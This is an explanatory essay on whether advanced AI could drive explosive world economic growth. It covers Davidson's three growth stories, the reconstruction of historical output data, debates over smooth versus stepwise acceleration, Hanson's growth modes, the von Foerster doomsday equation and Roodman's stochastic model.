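# Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth? The ignorance, standard and explosive growth stories

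## What 30 per cent growth would mean, and the three stories about it

Economic growth is the annual increase in the value of what an economy produces. World growth has averaged about 3 per cent a year since 1900. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most human work could raise the rate to 30 per cent a year or more, which they call explosive growth. Economists who forecast world output to 2100 generally don't expect this. The two groups disagree about which period of economic history is the better guide to this century, and about whether an economy in which machines do most of the work would grow as today's economy does.

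Tom Davidson's 2021 study *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* gave the debate much of its vocabulary. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, that funds work on risks from AI. Davidson sorted views about future growth into a standard story, an explosive growth story and an ignorance story.

### Output and its growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It covers goods such as food and phones and services such as haircuts and medical appointments, each counted at its price. Because what buyers spend becomes someone's income, GWP is also roughly world population multiplied by average income (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a plain-language companion to the study). GWP can double because there are twice as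 many people or because the same number of people are twice as rich. In practice, both population and average income have grown.

Growth in gross world product (GWP) differs from growth in output per person. Output per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2 per cent a year for some 150 years. GWP has grown faster because the population was rising and poorer countries were closing part of the gap with richer ones. At 30 per cent a year, the difference would matter much less. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, according to an Open Philanthropy post on long-run growth. Even if population growth returned to that peak, 30 per cent GWP growth would raise average income by about 27 per cent a year.

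The frontier is the group of countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person, and economists often use the United States to represent it. Frontier growth depends heavily on new methods and products. A poorer country can grow faster for decades by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere, which is called catch-up growth. China's long boom was catch-up growth, and even China never sustained more than about 10 per cent a year. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy, so catch-up alone could not keep GWP growing at 30 per cent a year for long.

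Some growth comes from adding workers and capital, meaning machines, buildings and other durable assets used in production. Economists attribute the rest to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a factory produces twice as much with the same staff and equipment, its TFP has doubled. TFP is the usual measure of technology, although it also includes the effects of better organisation and whatever statisticians failed to measure.

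In economics, exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the last. The rate can be low, although in everyday speech "exponential" tends to mean fast. Super-exponential growth has a rising rate, say 1 per cent one year, 2 per cent the next and 3 per cent the year after, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Sub-exponential growth has a falling rate. World population, for example, has doubled since 1973, but the United Nations projects that it will not double again this century. An economy that adds the same absolute amount every year also grows sub-exponentially, because that amount is a shrinking share of the total.

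These terms describe the shape of a growth path, whereas "explosive" describes only its speed. An economy whose annual growth rate jumped once from 3 to 30 per cent and stayed there would be growing explosively and, after the jump, exponentially.

### From 3 per cent to 30

Explosive growth means growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30 per cent a year. Compounding makes the gap between 3 and 30 per cent wider than it may look.

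| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3 per cent | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 4 per cent | 18 years | 1.5 |
| 10 per cent | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 20 per cent | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30 per cent | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

At 3 per cent annual growth, the world economy becomes about a third larger in a decade, while at 30 per cent it becomes almost 14 times as large. A century of 3 per cent growth multiplies output about 19 times, an increase that would take a little over eleven years at 30 per cent. People often describe 30 per cent growth as "ten times faster", which slightly overstates the difference, since the doubling time shrinks by a factor of nearly nine, but is close enough for most purposes.

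Davidson illustrated the tenfold speed-up with historical examples. Factories and homes in Britain and the United States switched to electricity between about 1880 and 1950, a change that would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. The first commercial mobile phone, released in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk after ten hours of charging. By 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, and at the faster pace that change would have taken about four years. The examples cover the spread of a technology as well as its invention, and spreading it requires rewiring buildings and retraining people. Not every field would have to speed up equally. Fundamental physics might advance no faster than today if other sectors made up the difference. Davidson added that explosive growth would not necessarily be good, because its value would depend on its effects on human welfare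 and the planet.

Critics accept the same threshold. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a doubling every two to three years as unprecedented even for developing countries in rapid catch-up. It also cites the historian Ian Morris's remark that ordinary growth of 3.5 per cent, continued for another century, would already transform the economy. Output would be about 31 times larger. The world in 2100 could therefore be very different even without explosive growth.

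The simple definition could count a recovery from disaster as explosive growth. If a catastrophe halved world output and output then grew by 40 per cent the following year, that year would qualify, although the world would still be producing 30 per cent less than before the catastrophe. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) avoids this problem by requiring GWP to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. When estimating probabilities, Davidson counted only growth above 30 per cent that lasted more than ten years, and measured it in output per person.

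In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's study, the economist Anton Korinek asked "growth in what?", since economists defined gross domestic product and its world equivalent from an explicitly human point of view. This hardly matters while people do most of the work and nearly all of the buying. But if machines came to make goods mainly for other machines, measured output and human living standards could diverge, and a figure of 30 per cent would be harder to interpret.

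### Why Open Philanthropy asked

Open Philanthropy focused its AI grants on what it called transformative AI. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) defined this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller.

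His colleague Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, defined it as AI that drives GWP growth of roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she described this as a doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra preferred to define such AI by its effect because that left open whether it would be a single program or many systems spread through the economy, and nobody would first need to settle whether a machine can have feelings. She granted that the definition was not concrete, so her forecast used a narrower stand-in, the date when someone could afford the computing power to train one model that would have this effect if copies of it worked everywhere.

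Because of the choice of stand-in, the estimate uses almost no economics. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, puts Cotra's result at about a 78 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2100. A note in the summary suggests that this result depends little on the definition in terms of GWP and mostly on comparisons with the computation done by brains and by evolution. Someone who knew only economic history might well have found the result not credible.

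Davidson set out to check Cotra's forecast against the economic evidence because its probabilities, about 80 per cent by 2100 and 50 per cent by 2050, seemed high to him for an extraordinary claim. If economists had strong grounds to expect growth of around 3 per cent until 2100, then AI that produced 20 or 30 per cent growth could not arrive before that date, however cheap computers became. Such grounds would have given reason to reject Cotra's forecast, but their absence does not show that the forecast is right.

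### The standard, explosive growth and ignorance stories

In the standard story, the steady growth of the last 150 years continues. Davidson defined it broadly, to include forecasts that growth will slow considerably by 2100 and forecasts that it will rise to, say, 4 per cent a year. Anyone who expects growth in the coming decades to stay within or near the range of the last century holds a version of this story, including people who expect AI to be a valuable but ordinary technology.

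The explosive growth story draws on a much longer record, in which annual growth of world output rose from about 0.03 per cent in the distant past to about 3 per cent in the twentieth century. If that acceleration resumed, growth could reach 30 per cent before 2100. The proposed mechanism depends on accumulable inputs, which are inputs that increase when output does.

Laptops are accumulable because an economy that produces more can buy more of them, and they help people produce more again. Workers are not accumulable in this way, since a richer economy today does not raise more of them. Davidson imagined giving a billion laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. World output would rise. A second billion would raise it by less, and after ten billion, another billion would make little difference because hardly anyone would be left to use them. If firms could also buy AI systems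 that do any work a person can do with a laptop, extra output could add to the workforce as well as to equipment, and the shortage of people would no longer limit output.

Before about 1880, people were accumulable too. More output meant more food, which supported a larger population, and more people came up with more ideas for raising output. Davidson calls this the ideas feedback loop. The demographic transition broke the loop, as rising incomes in rich countries no longer brought more children. In the explosive growth story, AI systems that take over research and other work could restore it, with machines in the role that extra people once had.

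People who hold the ignorance story trust neither of the other two. The growth rate rose greatly over history, then held steady in the leading economies for more than a century. They think nobody understands either fact well enough to say how long growth will stay steady.

| | Standard story | Explosive growth story | Ignorance story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred data | Output per person at the frontier, mainly since 1900 | GWP since about 10,000 BCE | Both records, with neither treated as a reliable guide |
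| Shape of future growth | Exponential or sub-exponential | Super-exponential for a time, until some limit slows it | No single shape; steady growth, explosion and other paths all stay open |
| Reason | Frontier technology has advanced steadily for over a century, and slower population growth may now slow it | The ideas feedback loop sped growth up before, and AI could restart it | The causes of past acceleration and of recent steadiness are both poorly understood |
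| What would count against it | A lasting rise in frontier growth far above its past range, or very fast growth in sectors big enough to lift the total | Proof that early growth did not accelerate gradually, or AI that replaces most workers while growth stays low | A well-tested theory that explains both the acceleration and the steady period |

The standard and explosive growth stories are forecasts, while the ignorance story is a judgement about how much confidence any such forecast deserves. Some of the evidence in the table's last row would take decades to appear. For instance, a lasting rise in frontier growth would settle the matter only once the rise was well under way.

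### Whether it will happen, and whether AI would cause it

Discussions of explosive growth often confuse whether it will happen by 2100 with whether it would follow if AI could do nearly all human work. Someone may be confident that such AI would cause explosive growth but think it unlikely this century because the AI is too far off. Another person may expect the AI within twenty years and still answer no to both questions, because slow experiments or scarce raw materials would limit growth.

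For the condition in the second question, Davidson had in mind AI that could replace people in most jobs, including cutting-edge research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. His rough minimum was a "virtual worker" that could do anything a top-quality human worker could do remotely. He thought a virtual worker would probably lead quickly to the necessary robots. A tool that makes office staff somewhat more productive falls well short of this condition.

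Davidson first estimated how likely a virtual worker was by 2080, which would leave about two decades for growth to reach 30 per cent. He then estimated how likely growth was to reach that rate once the virtual worker existed. He combined the two estimates to get his overall probability of at least 10 per cent for explosive growth this century. He also allowed a small chance of explosive growth from another cause, such as software copies of human brains, radical biotechnology or something nobody has yet thought of.

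Trends in computing and surveys of AI researchers help to estimate when the machines will arrive, but are little help in estimating their effect on output. Growth theory and economic history are more useful for that second question than for the first. An economist's forecast of GWP in 2100 depends on both, so a low forecast may mean that the economist doubts the machines will come, doubts they would change growth very much, or never considered them.

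## How the long record of world output was reconstructed, and what it shows

The explosive growth story depends on a record of GWP that runs back to about 10,000 BCE. Nobody measured output for nearly all of that time, so researchers reconstruct it by multiplying estimates of population and average output per person. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) details how he built such a series at Open Philanthropy. Davidson drew on this work.

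### Estimating population

For population, Roodman relied mainly on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas, which covers more dates before the Common Era than other sources. Such estimates draw on a few ancient censuses and on studies of how many people an area could feed under a given type of farming. Published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 per cent. But authors have tended to copy or adjust one another's figures, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent estimates would be.

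HYDE, a database that climate researchers use, combines the same older sources and interpolates between their dates. Its compilers put the error at about 1 per cent for 2000, 5 per cent for 1900, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for 1 CE and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE, but don't say how confident they are in these ranges. Taken literally, the range for 1 CE runs from 25 to 175 per cent of the published figure. Roodman gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones when he fitted his model.

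The most persistent critic of these figures is Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined the population series behind an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Eurasia, Africa and the Americas had little contact for much of this time, so their records might have offered several separate tests of any theory. Roodman considered using them but decided the data were too thin. McEvedy and Jones give only seven dates up to 1500 for the Americas, and Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, which leaves effectively a single history to test theories against.

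### Estimating income

Most long-run income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated world output for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and at shorter intervals after that. Roodman used Maddison's world estimates as of 2010, with 2014 updates for Western Europe from the Maddison Project, which continues his work. The updates included no new world totals, so the figures outside Western Europe are still Maddison's from 2010.

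The evidence is much better for a few individual countries. Roodman used France to represent the frontier, partly because its records are unusually good from 1280 onwards. They include wages and prices from building accounts at Chartres Cathedral. Davidson found that growth in output per person had also risen over the long run in France, England and the United States. For the ancient world, though, even the French series relies on general assumptions. Its values for 5000 and 10,000 BCE are copied from the world average.

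Maddison's estimates start in 1 CE. In 1998 the economist Brad De Long extended them back to one million BCE, using an argument from Thomas Malthus. If food limits population, a rise in income lets more children survive, so fast population growth is a sign of higher income. De Long found that from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He then used this relationship to estimate incomes in earlier periods from their population growth rates.

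Roodman objected that De Long had measured the relationship just as the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, then applied it to earlier periods when those conditions still held. De Long's extrapolation can be partly checked, because he started from Maddison's figures for 1820 onwards and Maddison later published estimates for earlier dates.

| Year | Income per person, De Long's method | Income per person, Maddison (2010) |
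|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | $404 | $467 |
| 1000 | $494 | $453 |
| 1500 | $512 | $566 |

De Long's method implies that incomes rose by 22 per cent over the first millennium, while Maddison estimates that they fell slightly. These estimates differ by only about 0.02 percentage points of growth a year. But total output in the distant past grew by only about 0.03 per cent a year, so an error that would be negligible today could change the apparent trend.

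De Long's method assumes part of what others have used the series to prove. In the ideas feedback loop, output and population raise each other. De Long assumed that income and population growth moved together before 1 CE, so a researcher who finds that pattern in the series is only recovering his assumption. Roodman's method has a milder form of this problem. He set income at a subsistence level of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and earlier. Up to 1500, he let income rise and fall with population between the dates for which he had income figures. As a result, his series shows average income falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death.

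This circularity has a limited effect on the broad picture because income per person changed so little. On Roodman's figures, it rose from $400 in 10,000 BCE to $566 in 1500, or about 0.003 per cent a year. Nearly all the growth in the series before 1500 therefore came from population. The evidence for acceleration depends on the population estimates, which also contain assumptions about farming and how many people it could support.

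De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four, to allow for new and better goods that ordinary statistics miss. Roodman left out this adjustment. He pointed out that goods also improved between 800 and 1800, though nobody knows by how much, so adjusting only the modern period would exaggerate the acceleration.

### Two tenfold rises in the growth rate

In the reconstructed series, annual GWP growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, then a little more than 150 years to reach 3 per cent. Output doubles in about 2,300 years at 0.03 per cent growth, 230 years at 0.3 per cent and 23 years at 3 per cent.

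Davidson used these figures to answer the objection that 30 per cent growth is too far outside experience to take seriously. Someone in 1750 could have said the same about 3 per cent, and someone in 5000 BCE about 0.3 per cent. He granted that reaching 30 per cent by 2100 would require a faster tenfold rise than either earlier one. But the second rise was also far faster than the first, and a person in 1700 who expected the next one to take thousands of years would have been badly wrong.

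The evidence is better for the second rise than for the first. Most of the second came after 1700, when population estimates are accurate to within about 25 per cent and improving. The evidence for the first comes from comparing growth before and after 1 CE, so it depends on the population estimate for that date. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated Garfinkel in the comments on his post, showed how much the case for the first rise depends on this estimate.

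On the usual estimates, world population grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which is far too much to be credible. On these estimates, then, growth must have been slower before 1 CE than after it. But suppose the population in 1 CE was higher than usually estimated, so that it only doubled by 1500. That rate implies roughly a hundredfold increase between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which Christiano found much more plausible. Growth then need not have accelerated at all between the spread of farming and 1500. The required correction is well within HYDE's error range. Christiano, who favours smooth acceleration, accepted that the population figures for 1 to 1500 probably cannot support any conclusion about growth rates.

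### Smooth acceleration or a single transition

This record has two main interpretations. In the first, growth accelerated fairly smoothly for thousands of years, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as especially fast stretches. In the second, growth in the farming era was slow and showed no lasting upward trend until about 1500, then rose through a single transition that ended by about 1900.

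Graphs have helped to make the first reading popular. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a widely read blog post, plotted the economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, and described the result as "a near-perfect straight line" up to the mid-twentieth century. This graph and a similar one by Roodman use a logarithmic scale for time, on which the period from 10 to 100 years ago is as wide as the period from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. The scale suits a process that speeds up, because equal widths contain roughly equal numbers of doublings, but it leaves little space for the disputed millennia. Christiano thought that was fair, and estimated that the years from 10,000 BCE to 1500 provide only about a third of the evidence that could distinguish between the two readings.

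A simple equation makes the dispute more precise:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. Any value above 0 makes growth super-exponential. If B is 0.5, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 41 per cent. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, a pattern called hyperbolic growth.

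Garfinkel tested whether growth had been hyperbolic from the start of farming to the twentieth century. He concentrated on the centuries before the industrial revolution, because everyone agrees that growth rose during it. The revolution can be explained as the continuation of an older trend only if that trend existed.

Garfinkel first fitted the equation to the McEvedy and Jones population figures up to 1700, using population in place of output. He estimated that B lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes 1, which counts against strict hyperbolic growth. The test provides little evidence about weaker acceleration, because the range includes 0, which would mean no acceleration, while its upper end is close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated for world output since 10,000 BCE. Garfinkel put little weight on the test because he considered the data very poor.

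He then turned to archaeological evidence that, he believed, economists had not analysed before. Archaeologists use radiocarbon to date charcoal, bone and other organic remains. More people leave more remains, so the number of dated finds from each century roughly indicates the population. In several regions these counts show a burst of growth in one period, which the original papers usually attribute to the start of intensive farming there. Garfinkel thought this looked more like separate jumps than a steady acceleration. Christiano objected that people who change their way of life also change what they leave behind, so the number of finds can jump without a jump in population. Neither of them was sure whether researchers defined "intensive farming" independently or just used the term for the moment when growth took off. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon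 data were of no use in the dispute.

He also used population estimates for China, which Christiano considered the only one of his datasets that was meaningful evidence by itself. Even for that data, Christiano expected that a model of gradual acceleration with realistic random shocks would fit at least as well as a few periods of constant growth. Neither of them ran that comparison in the exchange.

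Garfinkel concluded that there was very little evidence for a long hyperbolic trend, and that a one-off transition fitted the record at least as well. In the discussion he called the two readings about equally plausible, and thought that growth before industrialization may have been too irregular for any simple curve to describe.

In his reply, Roodman accepted much of the historical criticism but questioned the test. He argued that what matters for the future is whether B is above 0, and that evidence against a value of 1 does not settle that. He also wanted an explicit account of the random errors, because without one almost any curve can be said to fit. Garfinkel agreed with both points. Roodman also reported a result that favours a distinct transition. When he fitted his own model to output between 10,000 BCE and 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of the output that the world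 had reached by 1820. That chance is not very remote, but it does suggest that the industrial revolution was more abrupt than one would expect from gradual acceleration.

The other arguments are about which account to believe when the data don't settle the question. Christiano preferred smooth acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate eras, each with its own growth rate and starting date. He added that growth kept rising after 1500, the only period with decent data. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries would look the same, because it would begin in a few places and spread unevenly. The estimates for 1500 to 1800 are also still guesswork for most of the world. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, an unusual event, probably caused much of the population growth elsewhere in those centuries. It could be seen as a lucky accident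 or as the kind of discovery that a larger, better-connected world makes more often.

Garfinkel gave weight to what historians say about how differently economies worked before industry. Most people farmed, energy came from plants and muscle, goods moved at the speed of wind or animals, and organised research hardly existed. He doubted that one equation could describe both that economy and today's. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change harder to explain, unless something made them all change at once. Garfinkel cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who offers one such link. In Allen's account, trade raised English wages, and high wages combined with cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, after which growth began to sustain itself.

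Davidson's view was somewhat closer to the first reading. His sensitivity analysis suggested that growth had been super-exponential before the industrial revolution, but he listed the disagreement with Garfinkel as a question for further research. He suggested that the disagreement might come from the length of the series or the choice between population and output.

The choice between output and population data could matter a good deal. On Maddison's figures, income per person fell slightly between 1 and 1000 CE, then grew by about 0.04 per cent a year until 1500. Only an output series includes that upturn, so output can appear to accelerate when population does not. The length of the series also matters, because one that begins earlier contains more of the very slow growth of the distant past. Neither choice is plainly wrong, and a result that changes with them is not secure. Holden Karnofsky,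 who then led Open Philanthropy's work on such questions, still thought acceleration the better guess, though in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* he called the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had proposed a more elaborate version of the step-change view two decades earlier. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he described two million years of world output as three eras of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. He found that output grew a few hundredfold in each era, and that each new era's growth rate was more than a hundred times that of the era before.

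In the model, the economy's growth rate can jump even though each sector's growth rate stays the same. If farming starts as a tiny part of the economy but grows a hundred times faster than hunting, total output follows hunting for a long time because farming is too small to affect the total much. Once farming becomes the larger part, the whole economy's growth rate moves quickly to the farming rate. Hanson's estimates suggested that farming had replaced hunting, while industry and farming had worked alongside each other, which made the industrial revolution more gradual than the shift to farming.

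Hanson later wrote in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that output had doubled about every 15 years over the past century, some sixty times faster than under farming, which implies a doubling time of about 900 years for farming. His 2000 paper put the doubling time for hunting at about 224,000 years. Doubling every 15 years implies annual growth of 4.7 per cent, well above the 3 per cent average since 1900. Part of the gap may be due to Hanson's use of De Long's series, which included the extra allowance for better goods. Hanson's model also implied that the change to industry was unfinished, and that the doubling time would eventually fall to about six years, or growth of about 12 per cent a year. No such acceleration has happened, and Christiano counted the slow growth of recent decades as a problem for Hanson's model as well as for smooth acceleration.

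Hanson then considered what would happen if another era followed the pattern of the previous two. It might begin within the next century, and output would then double in a matter of days. A further 150-fold speed-up would cut a doubling time of six years to about two weeks, which is far faster than explosive growth requires.

Small changes in the inputs change this result a lot. Starting instead from the observed doubling time of 15 years and a sixty-fold speed-up gives a doubling time of three months. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, used an earlier version of the analysis to suggest a new era within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. A four-year doubling time means 19 per cent annual growth, which would not count as explosive. Hanson's forecast two years later put the doubling time in days.

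Three eras contain only two transitions. These can suggest how much growth typically speeds up, but they give almost no idea of how widely the size of the speed-up varies or whether to expect a third transition. Even the number of eras is uncertain, since Hanson found that a sum of four exponential curves fitted his data about as well as three combined in a more flexible way.

The estimated speed-up from hunting to farming also depends on population figures that are little better than speculation. Hanson rejected the estimates that Roodman later used for the period before 10,000 BCE, calling them "forty year old speculations", and chose newer ones. Roodman checked one of the replacements, a figure of half a million people between 500,000 and a million years ago, and found an apparent arithmetic error. The source's area and population density imply 9.65 million people, nearly twenty times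 as many.

Roodman's re-examination of Hanson's model was mainly theoretical. Taken literally, he wrote, the model implies that the beginnings of farming and industry were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become large enough to notice. It doesn't explain how the state of an economy at one time produces the next era. Roodman also saw that the pattern implies more than one further jump. If each era is a hundred times faster than the last and multiplies output by a similar amount, each must also be about a hundred times shorter. The eras would then follow one another faster and faster until growth became infinite, as it does under a smooth hyperbolic law. Someone who accepts Hanson's pattern therefore has at least as much reason to expect very fast growth eventually as someone who believes in smooth acceleration, unless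 they think the industrial revolution was the last transition of its kind.

### What holds even if the early figures are wrong

Growth must once have been far slower than it is now, whatever the flaws in the ancient data. Roodman put world output in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. If output had always grown by 3 per cent a year, the world would have produced about $11 in 1019. Even 0.3 per cent is too fast for most of history, because at that rate output would have grown more than a quadrillionfold between 10,000 BCE and 1700. Average growth over those millennia was therefore well below 0.3 per cent, and it has since risen more than tenfold.

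This arithmetic works only for averages over long periods, so it cannot show whether growth was already rising between the spread of farming and 1500, as a smooth law of acceleration requires. World totals also don't identify a cause, because more inventors, crops from the Americas and cheap English coal would all appear in them as more people and more output. Any date for a further rise in growth depends on which curve someone chooses to fit to the record, and on whether they think the period since 1900 still follows it.

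## What happens when the long-run curve is extended

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in *Science* for world population that closely matched the estimates for the previous two thousand years and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman later fitted the same kind of curve to world output, and his reaches infinity in about 2047. Nobody takes either date literally, but the way the first curve failed helps in judging the second.

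### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster and his colleagues began with the effect of crowding. In most species it slows growth, because animals compete for food and space. People can communicate and cooperate, so the team supposed that a larger human population would cope better with its environment and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, and obtained:

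population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The expression in brackets is the number of years left until doomsday. As it shrinks towards zero, population rises without limit. The formula's typical error was about 7 per cent. The figure 2026.87 means 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday, give or take five and a half years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of his work, Roodman (2020) took the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that the authors were writing tongue in cheek.

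The United Nations estimates that world population in November 2026 is about 8.3 billion. The table compares the formula with the population figures in Roodman's series and with that estimate.

| Year (middle) | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

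For three decades the formula underestimated world population. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post that lets readers adjust the curve, estimates that population fell behind it in about 2000. The exact year depends on the population series and how the exponent is rounded.

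The growth rate had fallen below the curve much earlier. The formula required population growth to keep rising, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3.8 per cent in 2000. Actual growth peaked in 1968, and by the mid-1970s it was below the required rate. Population stayed above the curve for nearly twenty more years only because it was already above it when growth fell short.

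Growth slowed because women had fewer children, about 2.5 each in the late 2010s compared with 5 in the early 1950s. In most of the world, families shrank while living standards rose, not because people were running short of resources. This makes the blog post's explanation, that the formula failed because it has no limit on resources, less convincing. Von Foerster's team had urged a reduction to a little over two children per family.

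The blog post also illustrates that past data only loosely determine when the curve reaches infinity. It reports that a curve with a different exponent still fits reasonably well and reaches infinity in about 2100.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

The equation from the previous section is a power law:

g = s × Y^B

Here g is the growth rate and Y is output. If output rises by 1 per cent, the growth rate rises by about B per cent of itself. Output rises by a fraction g each year, so the growth rate rises by a fraction B × g each year. Multiplying that fraction by g gives the absolute change:

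change in g per year = B × g²

This is easier to follow using 1/g, which is roughly proportional to the economy's doubling time. When g changes at the rate B × g², 1/g falls by exactly B every year. It therefore reaches zero after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the starting growth rate, and at that point growth and output are both infinite. If B is 0.5 and growth starts at 4 per cent, 1/g starts at 25 and falls by 0.5 a year, so it reaches zero in 50 years.

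Doubling times give the same result. If B is 1, each doubling of output takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 100 years, the next three take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and the total never exceeds 200 years, however many doublings are added. Output would therefore double an unlimited number of times within two centuries. Under exponential growth, B is 0 and every doubling would take 100 years, so the total time would grow without limit.

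In a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, population and technology can grow faster and faster forever without becoming infinite at any date. The growth rate in such a model can rise by the same amount with each doubling, instead of by the same percentage. The doublings might then take 100, 50, 33 and 25 years, and so on, and the total of that series has no upper limit. A record of accelerating growth is therefore weaker evidence for an approaching infinity than it may seem, because several accelerating curves can look alike over the range of the data.

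The power law has some basis in ordinary growth theory. Roodman gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so it adds four units of each input instead of one. With six units of each, output is 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

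This acceleration requires that more output lead to more of every input, including people and technology. If population or technology grows at a rate that output does not affect, the same equations can settle into steady growth. Von Foerster's curve failed when more output stopped leading to more children.

### Roodman's model of world output

Von Foerster's formula treats history as a smooth curve with errors around it. Roodman wanted a model in which a plague or a lucky invention would alter everything that came after. He borrowed the mathematics from finance, where economists describe a share price as a path that takes a small random step at every instant. In his model, the change in output over an instant is:

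dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term, with s, is growth from reinvested output. The second, with δ, allows for steady losses as equipment wears out and people forget skills. The last is a random shock, dW, whose typical size depends on σ and on the level of output. Without the losses and the shocks, the equation is the power law above. A shock has lasting effects because growth depends on output. A bad century leaves the economy smaller, so it grows more slowly and takes off later. Roodman chose the form of the random term partly because it makes the equation solvable, and he acknowledged that this could lead the model to misjudge how random history has been.

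His preferred version uses 35 observations of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He left out earlier dates because he thought technology became modern in character only after people had language to spread ideas. For the years after 1950 he used roughly one figure per decade, since the booms and recoveries in annual data could hide long-run acceleration. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a statistical test firmly rejected exponential growth.

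Each run of the fitted model produces an alternative history. In one set of twenty runs from 10,000 BCE, one economy reached infinite output by 3000 BCE, while others had not reached it by 5000 CE. The median date for reaching it was 1527. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths, which is a good fit for a model with four parameters.

Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable. But when he started the runs from actual output in 2019, the median date for reaching infinity was 2047, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 16 years either way, and the chance of never doing so was about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is correct, so it doesn't measure how likely the equation is to be wrong, which is the main thing in doubt.

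Explosive growth would begin a few years before output became infinite. With B at 0.55, an economy growing at 30 per cent a year is about six years from that point. Davidson reported that in Roodman's model, the median first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 per cent range from 2034 to 2065.

Roodman also fitted the model to other selections of the data:

| Data used | B | Median year of infinite output |
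|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |

Errors in the ancient output figures make little difference to the median date. When Roodman cut the oldest figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by progressively less, the date moved from 2047 to 2050. When he instead multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7, again with smaller changes to later ones, it moved to 2043.

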